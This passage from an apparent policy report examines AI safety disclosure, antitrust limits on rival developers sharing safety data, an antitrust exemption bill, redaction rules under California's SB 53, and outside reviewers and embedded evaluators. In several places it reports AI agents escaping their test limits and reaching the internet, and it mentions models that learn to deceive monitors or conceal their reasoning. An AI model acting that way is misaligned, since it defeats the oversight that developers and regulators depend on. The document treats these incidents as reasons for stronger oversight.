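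The thresholds make this explanation less convincing for start-ups, because a rule does little to keep a company out of the market if it exempts that company. Exempt companies might still avoid growing past the threshold. Those that do grow past it might struggle to hire an auditor if few auditors are licensed and the large developers have already booked them.

A large company is more likely to gain an advantage from a disclosure rule over other large companies. Anthropic's proposal for half-yearly risk reports, for example, would mostly burden rivals that do not yet write them. That alone does not make the proposal unfair, since any rule that requires a good practice costs more for companies that lack it. Legislators should ask whether the reports would make anybody safer, and whether a rival could meet the same goal another way.

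The history of SB 53 shows little sign of a deliberate effort to keep out new companies. Legislators' concessions to critics weakened the law, and one of those concessions, the higher revenue threshold, helped smaller companies. Industry influence on disclosure rules may do more harm by letting companies withhold useful information than by keeping out competitors.

Perault's proposal deserves the same scrutiny, because it comes from an investor in start-ups and would exempt start-ups that adapt other companies' models. He has a good reason for the exemption, but Anthropic might also have one for its six-month reports.

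### How disclosure can help competition

Buyers who cannot compare products tend to choose a famous name. A hospital, for example, will probably choose a well-known developer over a new one with better safeguards if neither publishes comparable results. A mandate that made both publish the same facts would help the newcomer if it could afford to produce the report and someone could check the other company's. In a brief filed in support of California, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues more broadly that transparency laws can break up large companies' monopolies on information about their systems (summarised in *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

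Regulators can also use disclosures about data to protect competition. If one developer has the exclusive right to an important collection of medical records, rivals may be unable to build an equally good medical model, and a competition authority can investigate the deal only if it knows about it. Bommasani and colleagues cite exclusive licences as a reason to disclose how developers obtain data.

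New companies can also learn from other companies' failures. A start-up that reads how agents escaped from a test environment can build a better one without first having the same incident. It probably has fewer security staff than a large developer to discover the weaknesses itself. But the states' incident reports are confidential, so newcomers will learn little from them unless the annual summaries include technical lessons.

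Rivals could use some kinds of shared information to coordinate prices or plans, which competition law forbids. A technical account of a failed safeguard is much less useful for that purpose than a price list or a release date.

### Weighing safety value against commercial value

These cases suggest three questions about any item that a government wants developers to disclose. How much would the item change an informed outsider's estimate of the danger? How much would a rival gain from it? Can the developer reveal the part that matters for safety without revealing the part that rivals want? The ratings below are rough judgements.

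| Item | Safety value | Commercial value | Can the two be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of data sources and their proportions | Low | High | Mostly: check for poisoned or illegal material and report the result |
| Whether the developer removed dangerous biological material | High | Low | Yes: keep the details of the filter private |
| Whether safety-test questions were in the training data | High | Low | Yes: the answer reveals little else |
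| Name of the model that produced synthetic data | Medium | Medium | Partly: publish that a model was involved and name it to a regulator |
| Account of a break-in by a model | High | Low to medium | Mostly: describe the event and the failed controls, but not how the developer built the model |
| Training method that improves both safety and performance | High | High | Hardly |

If disclosing an item has high safety value and low commercial value, a developer's claim that it is a trade secret should carry little weight. A safety law should leave out items with low safety value and high commercial value, such as a full list of data sources. Copyright or consumer protection may still justify requiring them, but a government should then defend the rule on those grounds.

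For the items in between, the level of detail matters more than the choice between disclosure and secrecy. California, for example, replaced a description of each dataset with a summary, and the EU accepted size bands instead of exact figures. Developers may also redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish under the state frontier laws, which raises the question of who checks the redactions.

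The last row is the hardest, because a rival that learns enough to copy the safety benefit also gets the commercial one. Delaying publication of the method by a year, for example, might help, because the developer would keep some of the reward for inventing it and other companies would still get it. But their models would go without the improvement for that year, and the developer would still lose some of its advantage if its newest models used the same method.

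## Can rival developers share safety data without breaking competition law?

American competition law, usually called antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but competitors may still talk to each other. Sharing information is risky mainly when it reveals what a company will do next.

### How shared plans hurt buyers

Suppose two developers of similar models are each deciding whether to release an upgrade in March or September. Rushing to release in March costs $20 million, and a developer that does so while its rival waits takes $50 million of profit from the rival. A developer that rushes therefore gains $30 million if its rival waits, and if the rival rushes too, it loses $20 million instead of $50 million. If neither knows the other's plan, each does better to rush, and customers get both upgrades in March.

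Now suppose the developers tell each other their plans every week. If one starts to rush, the other sees it and rushes too, so rushing costs $20 million and wins no customers. Both therefore wait until September. Neither has asked the other to wait, but buyers go six months without a better model. Shared plans can keep prices high in the same way, because a company gains little from a price cut that its rival will match at once.

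In the race models, where making AI safer slows development, a delay like this might also prevent a disaster. This makes AI an awkward case for antitrust law, because some developers want, for safety reasons, the kind of slowdown that the law exists to prevent.

### Condemned outright, or judged by effects

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, or "per se". The law firm Holland & Knight lists fixing prices, dividing up a market, rigging bids and restricting output. Once a court puts an agreement in one of these categories, it does not consider whether the companies meant well or whether anyone was harmed.

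Courts judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason". They look at what the agreement restricts, why the companies made it and what has happened in the market, then weigh its benefits for competition against its harms. Two bakeries that agree to bake less bread are breaking the law, but if they share the cost of a laboratory that tests flour for contamination, a court would consider whether customers are better or worse off. Courts normally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason too, though they may also take an exchange as evidence of a secret agreement.

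Safety is a weaker defence in competition law than one might expect. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. Companies may argue that working together gives buyers a better product, such as a model that has passed a harder test, but they may not argue that competition itself is the danger, which is close to the whole argument that advocates of a coordinated slowdown make.

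The legal risk therefore depends a lot on how companies set up their cooperation. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a joint investment in safety research that lets each company choose its own timetable. A court would probably see the promise as a limit on output.

### From a warning to an agreement

The ratings in this table are rough, and the details of a real exchange could change any of them.

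| What developers share | What a rival learns about future competition | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about an attack | Almost nothing | Low |
| Method for testing a model | Little | Low, unless they also agree not to sell models that fail |
| Result of a capability test | For a public model, little; for an unreleased one, the strength of a coming product | Low to medium |
| Planned release date | How long it can safely wait | High |
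| Agreement to delay | That the other company will not compete for a time | Highest; a court may condemn it outright |

Mondaq makes a similar distinction. Threat indicators, weaknesses in models, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques resemble the information that companies already share about cyberattacks. Capabilities, release timing, investment in training and the pace of innovation are riskier to share because they are closer to the decisions on which companies compete. Mondaq also puts technical standards in the riskier group. If a shared safety test costs $5 million to run and customers come to insist on it, a start-up may be unable to sell its model.

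Developers can make a capability result much safer to share legally by publishing it for everyone or waiting until the model is on sale. They could also send their scores on a hacking test to an outside body, which would tell all of them only that at least one model had crossed a dangerous level. Each developer would then know to strengthen its defences without being told whose model it was. Some would guess, because there are so few frontier developers, but a guess would be less useful for planning than a score and a date.

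### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

American companies used to have the same worry about sharing information on cyberattacks, because their lawyers advised that warning a competitor might raise antitrust concerns. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint statement to reassure them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the agencies as denying that antitrust "is – or should be – a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

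The statement covered technical information, such as signs of an intrusion, defensive measures and the signatures of malicious software. It did not give the same assurance about sharing information on prices, costs, output, customers or business plans.

In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face could have sent every large developer the network addresses behind the attack and asked whether any of them recognised the activity, which is very close to what the agencies had in mind. OpenAI could have used the same reasoning to warn rivals that agents in a hacking test had built a message board and reached the internet. The agencies' statement would have helped OpenAI much less if it had also told rivals how its unreleased prototype compared with their models, or when it expected to sell something similar.

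Another limit of the statement is that it covers only how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law. Customers, competitors and state governments can sue as well. A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses, so a company's lawyers have reason to worry even if the federal agencies are unlikely to sue. Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive in such cases but need not follow it.

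The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress passed in December 2015, lets companies exchange certain information, or help one another, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. Just Security points out that the Act does not cover the newer risks from AI, so a warning that a model had learned to deceive its monitors might fall outside it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the protection expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, and that the House has voted to keep it until 2035.

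Developers also lost some general guidance in late 2024, when the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines did not mention AI, but they showed lawyers how the agencies thought about joint projects.

### What developers already share

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the Forum, so warnings sent only to members would not reach them.

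Restricting membership of a data-sharing group can also cause legal trouble. If members shared something that a company needed to compete, and kept it from outsiders without a good reason, the outsiders could complain that the group was shutting them out. Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors receive reports would be easier to defend if any developer could join by contributing.

The Forum is most clearly cautious about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to give it similar abilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed large distillation campaigns by Chinese developers in 2026. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) cites public reports of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and millions of exchanges. The complaint is partly commercial, but distillation also affects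 safety because a copy may lack the original's safeguards.

Someone who opens 100 accounts with each of four developers might look like a crowd of ordinary customers to each one until the developers compare payment details and network addresses. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing this account information, along with patterns of use and "hashed" prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a code, so developers can check whether they received the same prompt without revealing its text to each other.

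Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Treating the two differently makes some legal sense. Companies can identify distillation by comparing technical evidence, much as they do after a cyberattack, but countering it might involve jointly refusing to serve certain customers, which is a boycott, or agreeing to hold back new models.

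The members could still do a good deal without such an agreement. A company that receives a list of suspicious accounts can decide by itself which to close.

It is hard to tell how much of developers' reluctance to share safety data is due to antitrust law. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns, but only off the record. A developer that would rather not share also has a reason to say that the law prevents it. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries discourage cooperation too. Its writers had developed a legislative proposal on the subject, so they have a stake in whether antitrust law is seen as the obstacle.

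Rival developers can test each other's models as well as exchange warnings. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings that August. This avoided most of the antitrust risk because the models were already on sale, customers could read the results too, and neither company had to reveal what it would release next. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, because the developer could fix problems before anyone relied on the model, but each company would learn how strong its rival's next product was. An outside evaluator could instead run the same tests on both companies' models and keep each company's results from the other.

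### The argument over a waiver

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down until safety work could catch up. He wanted embedded evaluators, and he wanted developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits. They could agree, for instance, that a model able to break into computer systems at a given rate must pass certain alignment checks before anyone develops it further. They could also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

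Amodei accepted that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support, possibly through "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his request as narrow, limited to cooperation on safety measures. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because the checks Amodei proposed could delay a model just as a fixed date would.

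But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. According to Asianet Newsable, which relays a Bloomberg report, the talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow down. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, since talks about safety practices need much less legal protection than a limit on training.

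Officials of both parties were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous products and contained no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies did not need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that the law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

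Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. If the leading developers agreed to pause for six months, each would keep its present customers and save the cost of competing. An agreement on checks that only they could afford would benefit them even more. According to PYMNTS, smaller technology companies feared an exemption would strengthen the largest ones. Kanter's assurance, however, is of limited use to a company worried about private lawsuits, because a former official cannot promise that nobody will sue.

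Stanley Woodward, who now runs the antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting" and pointed to the 2014 statement as a precedent. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. A company can also ask the department for a business review letter on whether it would challenge a specific plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, according to Just Security. That would be too slow for a warning about agents already attacking someone, but quick enough for a joint testing programme that will run for years.

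The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts it had chosen from across the political spectrum. The Chamber reports in *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) that most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. It quotes the experts without names and gives no vote count, so the report is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

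One panellist noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance as the technology changes, while a statute might be out of date within a few years. The same panellist doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition, because this is outside their expertise and might lead them to weigh many other social and economic aims too. At least one panellist would accept an exemption, and thought explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance.

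A different panellist wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, which would avoid much of the antitrust problem. If a law requires every developer to report break-ins to a regulator, the developers are obeying the law, not making an agreement with one another. The regulator can pass on the technical lessons without revealing release dates. A government could also impose a training limit itself, and it would be accountable to voters for the consequences.

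### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced an exemption on 23 July, well before Amodei's essay. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation of a model by a hostile state, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these.

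Banks's summary of the bill's main provisions is about threat information and joint defence, with China the most prominent threat. But the bill would also let companies coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), and the bill's text extends this to development and training.

| | Sharing information or help | Delaying or limiting a model |
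|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Dealing with a listed risk, and nothing else of substance | Reducing a listed risk, and nothing else of substance |
| Warning to the government | None | Written notice to the head of the antitrust division beforehand |
| Government approval | None | None |
| Who must prove the purpose in court | The companies | The companies |
| Express exclusion of price fixing, dividing markets and boycotts | Yes | No, though the purpose test still applies |

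The sharing half of the bill is fairly modest. It would protect much the same kind of exchange as the 2015 law and stop private suits that the companies could show to be unfounded. A company that receives information would have to use it for security and have reasonable controls against other uses. For example, a developer could not pass a rival's incident report to its sales team.

The delay half is much more ambitious. Just Security describes two situations in which a coordinated delay might help. In the first, several developers have models that are dangerously good at hacking, and want to limit access to trusted partners for a while so that nobody can distil them. One company's restraint would achieve little, because a copier needs access to only one of the models. In the second, several companies are willing to give the government 90 days to examine a new model, instead of the 30 days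 requested in a recent executive order. A company that did this alone would lose two months of sales to its rivals.

Both are good reasons for coordination, but the purpose test might be hard to pass. The two developers in the earlier example each saved $20 million by waiting until September. Even if they had waited for safety reasons, a plaintiff could argue that saving money was a substantial part of their purpose. A company that was behind its rivals would find it even harder to show that it agreed to a pause purely out of concern for the public.

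If the companies proved their purpose, the government would have little power to stop them. The Justice Department could still get an injunction by showing that the plan would probably increase the listed security risks overall, but under this wording, harm to customers would not be enough. An agreement that slightly reduced the risks but cost customers billions could go ahead. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, so those customers might not know the agreement existed.

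In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed an almost identical exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but it would have given the government more power to intervene. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have let the Justice Department or the FTC seek an injunction if either found that companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". It also would have protected the exchange of information to coordinate a delay, whereas the July bill expressly protects agreements to delay.

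### Is the exemption in the defence bill?

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so legislators often attach other measures to it. Reports about the Banks and Schiff proposal conflict. In September, Asianet Newsable relayed Bloomberg's account, based on one unnamed person, that the proposal had become part of the bill. Gold (2026) wrote that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year, although the headline, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes only an attempt.

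The official record shows less progress. The Congressional Record of 13 July 2026 lists the proposal among dozens of amendments that senators submitted that day, with a note that it should "lie on the table", which means the Senate had not yet considered it. The next day a vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed 50 to 46, and MeriTalk reports that the Senate had still not started that debate in early November. If senators had secured the exemption, they had presumably done so in negotiations over the text, not by a vote of the full Senate.

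The separate bills had also made little progress. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* shows that the Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* shows the same for the House version, with no votes by late August. Lau and colleagues describe lawmakers still negotiating additions to the final defence bill at the start of December. At that point the exemption was not law, and it was not settled whether the final bill would include it.

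### Permission is not a duty

Neither the 2014 statement nor the Banks and Schiff bill would require developers to share information. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that supports the bill, said that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". When OpenAI staff saw agents escaping their limits in May, an exemption would have helped by letting the company warn its rivals without worrying about an antitrust suit. But OpenAI could still have said nothing, and a warning would have taken staff time and embarrassed the company while mainly helping other people.

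A duty to share safety data would not settle whether developers may agree to slow down, either. Even if a law required every developer to report every break-in within 72 hours, an agreement between them to delay their next models would be as risky under competition law as before. The Banks and Schiff bill would protect such an agreement only through its separate clause on delay, which Congress could remove without weakening the protection for warnings.

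## Who should decide what is withheld, and how can that be checked?

When a developer blacks out a passage in a safety report, readers cannot tell whether the passage described a valuable training method or a monitor that failed for a week. The developer knows, and it may benefit from secrecy either way. It is still the obvious party to make the first decision, because it understands its own secrets and has the document before anyone else. It is harder to find someone else who can read the full text, judge the decision and correct a bad one.

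### What SB 53 allows

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish documents such as a safety framework and a report on each new model. A developer may redact what is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law, but the bill does not list avoiding embarrassment as a reason for redaction.

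In the published version, the developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows. The developer must also keep the redacted text for five years, so an investigator could compare the published and full versions after an accident.

Because redactions must be "necessary", a developer that removes more than it needs to has arguably failed to publish a compliant document, and the attorney general could sue it. But the law doesn't assign anyone to check redactions, and it doesn't expressly give anyone the right to demand the full text. The attorney general could try a subpoena, but would first need a reason for suspicion, and the evidence for that might be in the removed passage.

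Developers have the opposite complaint. Martinez (2025) points out that they are allowed to redact what they publish but not what they send to the state, and that their work often involves other companies' confidential information. The risk to that information is limited because the state receives mostly short summaries and keeps them confidential.

### Can trade secrecy defeat the purpose?

Almost any valuable information that a company guards can be a trade secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), written two weeks before SB 53 became law, argues that such a broad ground for withholding information could make publication pointless. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new, efficient safety test that rivals could copy once they knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully black out the whole test, and readers would not know whether it was any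 good. Companies can also claim secrecy for passages that probably don't qualify, since a court usually decides the question only if somebody sues.

Hattingh proposes barring developers from using trade secrecy to hide information "necessary to reasonably inform the public about the nature and extent of catastrophic risks", though they could still redact for security. A developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing from the company and considering other ways to disclose the same facts. American rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government contest secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

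A developer could object that a tougher rule on redaction would produce less detailed documents. SB 53 does not set how much detail a framework must contain, so a company that could not redact a valuable method might describe it vaguely or never write it down. The full version would then be less useful to a regulator, and the public would see no redaction to show that anything was missing. This is a good objection to the rule on its own, but the rule would work better with a list of minimum contents, such as how the developer ran each test and what it found.

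Hattingh also gives a reason to act early. A company can claim compensation for a lost trade secret if it reasonably expected the government to respect its secrecy, as in the *Monsanto* case. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but the court inferred the expectation from a long tradition of letting them keep their ingredients secret. If AI laws protect every trade secret for a decade, developers may be able to make the same argument.

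### A regulator reads the full text

A regulator is the only possible checker that the developer neither pays nor chooses. Hattingh compared four state bills and found that only California's gave the state no right to request an unredacted framework. The final California law did not add one. The other three bills did not require officials to ask, or explain what they could do with the text. In the European Union, developers that follow its code send the AI Office the fuller version without being asked.

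Checking every redaction would be manageable. If ten large developers each published ten documents a year with five redactions in each, there would be 500 passages to check. At three hours each, one official could read them all in 1,500 hours, somewhat less than a working year. It would be harder to find an official who can tell whether a redaction protects a real secret.

A regulator that only reads reports may also miss errors in the underlying tests. It can compare the public version with the full one, but the developer wrote both. If the developer ran a test badly, the full version will contain the same wrong result as the public one.

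### An outside reviewer reports on the redactions

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times, and its reviews are the best evidence of what an outsider with the full text can find. Two of the reviews covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

| Anthropic's report | What METR saw | Redactions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
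| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Full text, internal review, written answers, one employee interview | Justified on balance | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Full text, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Mostly fair | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 (2026) | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | None to review | Agreed, but found the report's own evidence inadequate |

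In the two sabotage reviews, METR considered how much Anthropic had withheld, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. Making these small corrections required access to the full text.

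METR sometimes achieved more by asking questions than by judging redactions. In 2025, Anthropic initially told METR that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for what it writes may learn to conceal its reasoning. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic looked again when METR asked for details, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

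The third review found a mistake that redaction had not hidden. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none thought it met the threshold. Five had initially given answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question. The other fifteen said only that the chance was below 50%, the lowest option on the form. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the company had to fix.

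Rules about redactions do not cover omissions of this kind, because a developer can redact only what it has written. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might cover a serious omission, but not one made reasonably and in good faith. METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave its non-public evidence out of the third report.

The arrangement also gave Anthropic a lot of control. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It did not use the veto, and its checks led METR to reword one minor point. A company could use such a veto to suppress every critical review. METR was allowed to say throughout that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it was never published. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove confidential details but not block a review.

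METR had more freedom in a later project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that nothing left out was important to its conclusions, except where noted. This statement is very useful to readers who will never see the missing text, provided that the reviewer would have been free to say that something important was missing.

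All of this evidence comes from companies that agreed to outside review, and a company with more to hide might refuse it. Even Anthropic doesn't always get outside review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### Auditors test compliance

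An auditor checks whether a company did what it promised in its framework. Illinois will require such audits from 2028. California's SB 53 does not require them, though the state's advisers have proposed outside assessments.

An audit proves little if the promise it checks is vague. A company that promises "regular" checks of its monitors could pass with one check a year, while one that promises weekly checks would fail if it missed two. Auditors may also be unsuited to ruling on redactions. Hattingh doubts that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to decide disputed trade secret claims, which need evidence and legal argument.

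The developer normally also pays the auditor. If an audit brings in $2 million a year and the developer can switch firms, an auditor that reports serious problems risks losing the next year's fee. Licensing auditors helps if the licence is worth more to them than any one client. Having the regulator assign the auditor and collect the fee from the developer would also help, because the developer could no longer choose its auditor and taxpayers still wouldn't pay for the audit.

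### Evaluators work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator present during training could also learn whether the monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to an alert.

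Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to confirm or disprove each of a developer's own safety claims and report the results publicly. This suits confidential material. If a company claims that it monitors all its internal agents, an evaluator can say, without revealing how the monitor works, that the claim is true, false or impossible to check. Apollo warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. Apollo hopes to do such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in developers adopting the idea.

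Anthropic has moved faster than OpenAI on independent evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

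How financially independent evaluators should be is unsettled. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic will pay directly. The two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold its shares, but a valuable business partnership creates much the same temptation to favor the company.

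The teams are also small. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, and Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that bank examiners have larger teams and decades of established practice. His criticism is fair if the public expects a full audit. Six people can still test a handful of important claims, as long as they also publish what they had no time to check.

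| Check | Who pays | Who chooses | What the public may get | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Taxpayers | The law | A fuller version, if a challenge succeeds | A court decides; SB 53 itself provides only for a fine |
| Outside reviewer | Often the reviewer, if it is a nonprofit | The developer | A review without confidential details, unless the developer can veto it | The reviewer publishes its objections; the developer need not act |
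| Auditor | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | A redacted report in Illinois | Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would get the assessor's report directly |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer or the evaluator | The developer | Results, on agreed terms | The developer can ignore the finding or end a voluntary arrangement |

The regulator is the most independent and the embedded evaluator knows the most, so the two would work best together. An evaluator could send the regulator a confidential note whenever it thought a redaction hid something important. The regulator would then know where to look, and the developer could not stop the complaint by ending the evaluator's access.

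### Matching detail to the recipient

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed several versions of a document, rather than the two that disputes over redaction often assume. Governments would get the full version, rivals a narrower one, and independent experts roughly what rivals see. A developer could tell some government agencies about a dangerous capability without telling all of them. Reports to rivals could omit the developer's name, while trusted government bodies would know it.

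Lawmakers have adopted only the distinction between what the public may see and what the state may see. Sharing with rivals still depends on voluntary bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and most outside experts see confidential material only if a developer invites them.

Suppose an unreleased model breaks into 26 of 40 simulated company networks, compared with 9 for the developer's previous model. In two of them it used a software flaw that nobody had reported. The developer could share the result like this:

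| Recipient | When | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | During testing | The tasks, the model's transcripts, and access to the model without its filters | Sales plans |
| Regulator | Within days | Both scores, the two flaws, who is using the model internally, and the planned release date | Little of importance |
| Rival | Before release | That some developer's model can now do this, and which defences worked | The developer's name, the scores, the release date and the unrepaired flaws |
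| Public | At release | That the success rate has almost tripled, whether the result crossed the company's danger level, and what safeguards it added | The tasks, and any flaws still awaiting repair |

The regulator and the evaluator could catch different mistakes. If the public version said only that hacking ability had "improved", the regulator would know from the two scores that this was misleading. The evaluator could give the model more time and find that it broke into 33 networks, which would show that the developer's test had been too short. The public could not discover either problem. Rivals can read whatever the public reads, so a separate version for them matters only before release.

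Kolt and colleagues would have developers share more with rivals, including the results of hacking tests and a technical description of safeguards. That seems reasonable for a model already on sale. But sharing an unreleased model's test scores could intensify a close race and raise antitrust concerns, and rivals can strengthen their defences without those scores.

### Reports that leak or get stuck

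A confidential report is more likely to leak when more offices hold a copy. If each office has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak rises to about 18% with ten offices. SB 53 therefore restricts reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Officials could lower the risk further by reading the most sensitive passages at the developer's offices and taking away only their own conclusions.

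Tight control can also keep a warning from the people who need it. For example, California and Illinois may be unable to share the internal-use summaries with federal agencies. Arnold and Llerena note that most of a report's cost is in producing it, so passing it on adds little. The EU's AI Act permits confidentiality agreements with other countries, so US federal officials might one day get information from the EU that a state agency could not give them.

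A sensible rule would name the agencies that may receive a report and hold each to the same confidentiality rules. California does part of this for incident reports by requiring officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before forwarding one. Arnold and Llerena would also let governments warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate.

### Employees who know what is missing

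Employees who have seen both the full document and the public version may be the only people outside management who know if a redacted "trade secret" is really an account of a failed safeguard. Such a redaction would violate SB 53, and an employee who reasonably believed this had happened could report it.

SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to any employee who makes a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report. An older California law still protects other employees who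 report violations.

The protection in SB 53 covers employees' disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. The law doesn't name outside evaluators, although they rely on employees to tell them where to look. In 2025, METR asked to interview Anthropic's staff to check the company's written answers, but it had spoken to only one employee by the time it finished its review.

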